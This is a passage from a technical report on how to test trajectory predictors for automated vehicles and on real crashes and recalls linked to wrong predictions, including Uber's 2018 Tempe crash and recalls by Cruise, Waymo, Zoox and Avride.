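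The 60% figure is the share of scenes in which a search can find a failure, not the share of unfamiliar roads on which predictors fail. The experiment also predates QCNet and the models that followed it, so it covers only an earlier generation of predictors. The test is still useful because the failure is easy to recognize and can be large. If a car drives at 25 m/s around a bend with a radius of 1,000 m and the predictor assumes it will go straight, the predicted position after five seconds is off by 125² / (2 × 1,000) = 7.8 m, which is more than two lane widths.

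Another way to test a predictor is to remove vehicles that should not affect its prediction. In *CausalAgents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had people mark the road users that influenced the driver in scenes from Waymo's dataset, and then deleted the others. The driver would behave the same way without them, yet the predictors' minADE changed by 25 to 38%. The labelers may have overlooked some influences, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large in every model tested.

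In the highway attention example, an irrelevant vehicle affects the forecast. The distant car in the left lane had a value of 0 but still took 9% of the attention. Deleting it raises the weights of the truck and the ego vehicle to 0.73 and 0.27, because the weights must add up to one. The output rises from 0.47 to 0.52, favoring a lane change more strongly. A network can learn to compensate for this during training, but ordinary recordings never show the same scene with and without the distant car.

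Someone could also mislead a predictor deliberately by manipulating its inputs, so developers need security tests as well as tests with accidental errors.

### Noisy and missing tracks

Recorded datasets give predictors cleaner tracks than a vehicle has on the road. Suppose the ego vehicle measures the car's sideways position with a random error of 10 cm. If it computes the sideways speed from two positions 0.1 s apart, that speed has a standard deviation of

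0.1 × √2 / 0.1 = 1.4 m/s.

A car that changes lanes in three seconds moves sideways at only 1.2 m/s, so noise alone can look like a lane change. A longer track makes up for much of the noise, since the standard deviation of the estimated speed drops to 0.14 m/s when the positions are one second apart.

Training on noisy tracks also helps, as it did in the emergency steering experiment. Developers should still test the predictor on their own tracker's output, including its gaps and ghost tracks, before they trust an error measured on a public dataset.

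Hidden vehicles need a separate test. Tran and colleagues compared road users that had complete tracks with a group that included incomplete ones, and found that track completeness did little to explain the gap between prediction error and driving performance. But their simulator supplied perfect perception data, so the result is weak evidence about real sensors. Drone recordings such as highD allow a better test. Engineers can calculate which vehicles the ego vehicle's sensors would have missed, delete those tracks from the predictor's input and keep them for scoring the forecast. If this removes the truck from the highway scene, the predictor loses the main reason to expect a lane change, and its forecast should become less certain. A predictor that instead becomes more confident that the car will stay in its lane has wrongly assumed that the hidden part of the road is empty.

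### Rare maneuvers that the average hides

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, argue that training on average displacement error biases forecasts toward ordinary driving and away from rare dangerous behavior. They do not test this effect in isolation, but simple arithmetic supports the concern. The cut-ins from the right that Krajewski and colleagues found involve about 0.8% of the vehicles in highD. Suppose a predictor has an average error of 3 m for these cut-ins and 1 m for all other cases. If an update raises the cut-in error to 5 m and lowers the error for other cases to 0.95 m, the overall error falls from 1.02 to 0.98 m, even though forecasts have become much worse for the cars most likely to cause a crash.

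Separate results for each maneuver show such a change. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on nuScenes alone, its brier-minFDE was 2.58 for vehicles going straight, 4.85 for left turns and 8.13 for U-turns to the right. Training on all three datasets reduced these values to 2.31, 2.82 and 2.98, so the rare maneuvers improved the most with more data.

They also grouped the cases by a Kalman filter's position error after 6 s. The larger training set lowered the error from 4.52 to 2.97 in cases where the filter was off by 30 to 50 m. Where it was off by 50 to 100 m, the error barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20. More data of the same kind may therefore do little to reduce error in the hardest cases.

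This grouping suits city traffic better than highways. If the car behind the truck moves into the left lane at a steady speed, a Kalman filter's forecast is off by only 3.5 m, so the case counts as easy even though this maneuver could cause a collision. If the car instead brakes at 2 m/s² in its own lane, the forecast is off by 36 m and the case counts as harder, although the ego vehicle can drive past. Developers need to select test cases by their importance to the ego vehicle, as Bouzidi and colleagues did when they looked for road users heading for the same spot.

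Xiong and colleagues propose training a network mainly to predict risk, with trajectories as a secondary task. The network searches recorded traffic for dangerous scenes that engineers can use in later tests. On the FLUID dataset, it ranked a random hazardous scene above a random harmless one in about 79% of cases. It is useful for sorting large amounts of data, but would miss too many hazardous scenes to be the only filter.

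### Checking a risk estimate against crashes

A risk estimate can be wrong even when the forecast is good, because the risk calculation can add its own errors. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) also notes that time to collision and similar measures are not calibrated against recorded collisions.

To validate a risk estimate, engineers first run it on ordinary driving and choose a threshold that causes an acceptable number of alarms. They then replay real crashes and near-crashes with the same threshold. An event counts as missed if the warning comes too late to help or does not come at all. The warning lead time is the time from the start of the warning to the impact. Finally, they count false alarms on ordinary driving that they did not use to choose the threshold. Lead times mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a system that always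 warns has the longest lead time.

In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps with 658 reconstructed crashes. They set the thresholds using 44,180 encounters from Germany, China and the United States that ended harmlessly but would have been collisions if the road users had kept moving as they were. A warning counted only if it stayed on until the crash.

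Their own measure, evasive acceleration, is the smallest constant relative acceleration of two vehicles, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. If the car in the highway scene is already in the left lane, directly ahead of the ego vehicle, and both vehicles are 2 m wide, an acceleration of about 0.16 m/s², almost entirely sideways, would avoid contact. Braking alone would require 0.5 m/s². After three seconds without a reaction, evasive acceleration has risen almost sixfold to about 0.92 m/s², while TTC has fallen from 5 to 2 s.

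The table shows the median lead time at two thresholds. The looser threshold raises a false alarm in 10% of the harmless encounters and the stricter one in 0.5%.

| Measure | Lead time, 10% false alarms | Lead time, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.1 s |
| TTC extended to two dimensions | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
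| *Average time between alarms on highways* | *11 min* | *220 min* |

Most people would switch off a system that raised an alarm every 11 minutes. At the stricter threshold, evasive acceleration gives 1.1 s of warning in the median crash. With that much warning and brakes that responded instantly, braking at 5 m/s² could prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 2 × 5 × 1.1 = 11 m/s. This warning is useful for automatic braking but leaves a human driver very little time to react.

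There are two reasons to be cautious about evasive acceleration's advantage over the other measures. The crashes and the harmless encounters come from different sources, so a measure may score well by detecting differences in how researchers produced the tracks. Evasive acceleration also treats escape as equally easy in every direction, even if there is a barrier to the side. None of the measures worked well three seconds before impact, when evasive acceleration ranked a crash above a harmless encounter in about 69% of cases, compared with 57 to 64% for the others. Predicting the drivers' next actions might help most at this point, but Cheng and colleagues deliberately left learned predictors out of the comparison.

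*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that needs no crash data for training. It learns from ordinary traffic how much space road users normally keep in a given situation, such as at certain speeds and headings. The less space two vehicles have compared with normal, the higher the estimated risk. Developers can add further conditions, such as weather or lighting, without inventing a new rule for each.

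*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tests its method on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version that used only the vehicles' current motion gave a median warning time of 2.6 s. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.9, where 1 would mean that some threshold catches every dangerous event without a false alarm. Adding information about the situation improved the results.

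The 2.6 s is not directly comparable with the 1.1 to 1.8 s for evasive acceleration, because the events and false-alarm rates differed. The precision–recall figure also depends on the proportion of test cases that are dangerous, and almost no situations on the road are. Another weakness is the assumption that normal spacing is safe. If most drivers in the training data follow too closely, the network will assign a low risk to tailgating.

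Near-crashes add many more events to a test, but they are harder to interpret than crashes. If a driver swerves at the last moment, an estimated collision probability of 90% just before the swerve may have been correct even though no collision followed. Engineers have to judge what would have happened without the swerve, and their assumptions affect the result.

Crash records alone can't show whether a collision probability is calibrated either. That would require records of all the situations with an estimate of, say, 1%, including the many that ended harmlessly, and in some of those the ego vehicle braked because of the estimate. Engineers can check the parts of the calculation more easily. Ordinary highway recordings contain enough lane changes to test the 30% chance that the car pulls out, and enough cars closing on others to test the standard deviation of 0.75 m/s in closing speed. Engineers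 can then use crashes and near-crashes to check whether the complete estimate rises early enough.

The number of events limits what any such test can prove. If a system warns in time in all of 300 crashes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same level that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 km takes about 30,000 km of driving without any.

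### An order for the tests

Developers can start with the cheapest tests and move on to the next only when a predictor passes.

| Step | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the predictor with constant velocity on roads left out of training. | It is hardly more accurate, or its advantage exists only on familiar roads. |
| 2 | Measure errors separately for cut-ins, hard braking and turns. | The average improves while one of these groups gets worse. |
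| 3 | Check calibration overall and for cut-ins. | Cut-ins occur more often than predicted, or cars leave their predicted regions too often. |
| 4 | Test in a new city and on another dataset. | The error rises sharply, or the predictor stays just as confident while it rises. |
| 5 | Bend the road, delete irrelevant vehicles, add tracking noise and hide relevant vehicles. | Forecasts leave the road, change without a reason or become more certain with less information. |
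| 6 | Drive in simulation at real speed, with both replayed and reacting traffic, and repeat the replayed scenes with an oracle. | The vehicle collides more often than with a simple predictor. If it also collides with the oracle, the planner or the simulation needs work first. |
| 7 | Fix the warning threshold on ordinary driving, then replay crashes and near-crashes. | Warnings are missing, or start too late for braking to prevent the collision. |
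| 8 | Run the system on a vehicle in ordinary traffic without letting it brake or steer. | It raises more false alarms than the threshold should allow. |

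## Crashes and recalls involving wrong predictions

Official documents link several failures of automated vehicles on public roads to wrong predictions and describe four of them in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, analyzed one of the four, a fatal crash, using the vehicle's own data. The companies described the other three in recall reports filed with NHTSA. Such a recall seldom takes a car off the road. The company has usually updated its fleet already, and the report publicly describes what was wrong with the old software.

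### Tempe, 2018: a track that lost its history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a human operator on board. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the SUV detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly predicted her path.

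The software predicted an object's motion from its class, which supplied a likely goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from its past positions, which showed how it was moving. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only while it classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

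| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
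| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Can no longer steer around it, holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |

When the pedestrian's classification briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would move along the road, although she was walking across it. A constant-velocity model that kept her tracking history would probably have predicted her path better. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved more than 7 m across the road in the last 5.2 s before the crash, about the width of two lanes.

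The SUV could also have stopped in time if it had started braking 3.9 s before the crash, when it was about 74 m from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the deceleration by up to 5 m/s² each second, so the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. When the software recognized the danger 1.2 s before impact, only about 22 m remained, and stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s².

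The software's emergency response made things worse. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After it, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact speed. The operator was looking down toward a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors.

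Uber then changed the predictor to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognized the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, so the result shows that it repaired this fault but not how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

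The same fault could affect any tracked object. In the highway scene, the car's drift toward the lane line raised the probability of a lane change from 10% to 30%. If the software briefly mistook the car for a motorcycle and discarded its tracking history, the probability would fall back to 10% until new positions showed the drift again.

### San Francisco, 2023: the hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car at first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and the bus began to slow. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section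 would follow it, so the car braked too late.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the speed at impact at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and reports no injuries. Remembering hidden objects usually helps, but here the software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden section than to its measurements of the visible section.

Cruise introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January 2023 and installed a corrected version on 25 March, two days after the crash. The recall report does not explain what the correction changed. Because an update can introduce new faults, developers need to repeat their prediction tests for every release.

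### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backward and at an angle. The pickup extended into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records low relative speeds and no injuries in either collision.

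In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes the wrong predictions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, but does not say where the software expected the pickup to go. One plausible explanation is that the predictor relied too heavily on the direction a vehicle faces. If a vehicle travels at 10 m/s with its body turned 10° from its direction of travel, a model that moves it along its own axis will place it 3.5 m too far to the side after two seconds. The forecast would then show a clear lane where the pickup actually was.

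Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days later and updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. Until its update, each car could make the same mistake. Treating the errors of different cars as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of a second collision with the same pickup.

### Las Vegas, 2025: a car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The underlying problem, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), is that when a car edges out of a driveway and then stops, a robotaxi driving faster than 40 mph (64 km/h) may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi may then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time.

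The Zoox robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right because it predicted that the car would keep moving, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). The driver instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. Presumably it had planned to pass behind the car, so the car was in its path when the driver stopped.

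Zoox paused its driverless service after the crash. Two days later, simulations and analysis indicated that the problem occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h), and Zoox resumed driving on slower routes. It finished updating all 270 vehicles on 17 April. Zoox does not explain why speed matters or what the update changed. Speed may matter partly because it increases stopping distance. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about 27 m from 64 km/h and 10 m from 40 km/h.

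### Sorting the faults

The cases involve four kinds of fault, and some cases involve more than one. The last column of the table is inferred from the methods described in earlier sections.

| Fault | Cases | Safeguard that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lost history | Uber | Keep past positions when the class changes, and run a simple motion model that ignores class |
| Wrong model of the object | Uber, Cruise, Waymo | Compare each forecast with the motion that follows, and distrust the model when they disagree |
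| Overconfidence | Zoox | Check calibration separately for cars that edge out and stop |
| Plan committed to one future | Zoox | Keep an escape path in case the likely future does not happen |

Collecting more data would not fix all of these faults. More recordings of towed vehicles might improve predictions of how they move. But if the software discards an object's past positions, the predictor cannot use them, no matter how many examples it was trained on.

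An earlier Cruise crash also involved a plan that relied on a single prediction. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes how a driverless car was turning left across oncoming traffic on 3 June 2022 when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, but the other car went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

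Cruise argues that its car had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. In their report, police placed most of the blame on the speeding driver. However, Cruise determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. A planner that prepared for the other driver either to turn right or to go straight might also have found a safer path.

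### Which safeguards might have helped

The best evidence for a safeguard comes from the Tempe crash. The SUV had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system braked 1.4 s before the original impact, which slowed the SUV enough for the pedestrian to leave its path in 17 of the variations. In the other three, the SUV hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

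These results support having a second system that does not depend on the main predictor. Uber later kept Volvo's braking system active during automated driving, after changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing on which system's braking commands would take priority.

A similar check on the visible part of the bus might have prevented the Cruise collision. If the bus had stopped, a car hitting it at 16 km/h would have needed about 2 m more to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s². A car travelling at 9 m/s covers 2 m in just over 0.2 s, so braking slightly earlier in response to the measured gap might have been enough.

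In Phoenix, the pickup kept moving along the road while its body pointed in a different direction. If the software had compared its recent forecasts with this motion, it could have detected the repeated errors and widened the predicted region or fallen back on constant velocity. This would have worked only if the car had observed the pickup for long enough before reaching it. Waymo could also have warned the rest of its fleet after the first contact, although several minutes may not have been enough time to understand what had happened.

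The Zoox case is harder because contingency planning also relies on the predictor. Suppose one in five cars that edge out of a driveway stops before entering the lane, but the predictor gives stopping a probability of 0.05%. A planner with the 0.1% limit used earlier would accept a plan that hits every car that stops. A contingency planner would not help if the predictor left stopping out of its list of futures. A fallback based only on physical limits would still allow for a stop, since any moving car can brake, but the robotaxi would have to slow down for many cars that pose no danger.

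Unnecessary braking can cause a crash. Zoox reported to NHTSA that on 28 April 2024, one of its test vehicles in San Francisco wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle passing between lanes and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days earlier, another Zoox test vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist ran into the back. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that sudden braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

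Uber used its one-second delay to try to avoid this kind of harm. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). The result may not apply at highway speed, where a safeguard has to act earlier, when the forecast is less certain.

### What the records leave out

Apart from the Tempe investigation, these accounts come mainly from the companies whose software failed. The companies decide which details to publish, and sometimes disagree with the regulator about whether there was a defect. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither of its 2024 braking problems was a defect. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it filed the report on the left-turn crash in deference to NHTSA's position. A less cooperative company might have published less about the same fault.

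The documents also rarely make clear whether the faulty component was learned. Uber's goals for each class suggest that people wrote at least some of its prediction rules. Cruise's account of the bus could describe either a programmed assumption or one that a network learned from data. Waymo left the cause field blank in its report on the pickup. These cases therefore cannot show whether the attention-based predictors described earlier are safer than older methods.

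A recent recall shows how difficult it can be to identify a prediction fault. Avride, which operates automated cars with a human supervisor on board, filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* in August 2026. The report covers 223 vehicles whose software could steer into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle there. The company blames constraints under which the software may perform inaccurate lateral maneuvers "with high confidence", but it does not mention prediction. The software may have wrongly expected other drivers to make room, failed to detect them, or ignored a correct forecast. Avride's remedy prevents lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict, but this does not show which explanation is right.

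In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in which Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid objects (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). The number of relevant events is unclear. Avride writes that the agency cited 21 incidents, while Carrier Management (2026) reports 16 crashes of concern, one of which involved a minor injury. The two figures may count different things.

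Many other recalls concern faults that even a perfect forecast of surrounding traffic would not by itself have prevented. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, as seven did in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes two further recalls involving closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports on a vehicle that entered an active fire scene.

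The rate of wrong predictions is also hard to calculate from recall reports. Cruise reports one crash like the 2022 collision in 123,560 driverless left turns. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 22,000 to one in 5 million. For the bus crash, Cruise cites more than a million driverless miles, but only the miles driven after the January 2023 release are relevant to how often the fault caused a collision. Neither figure includes wrong predictions that caused no crash because another driver braked or the road was clear.

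A completed recall does not prove that the new software works. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether an earlier Waymo update had kept its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents reported to the agency occurred after the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.
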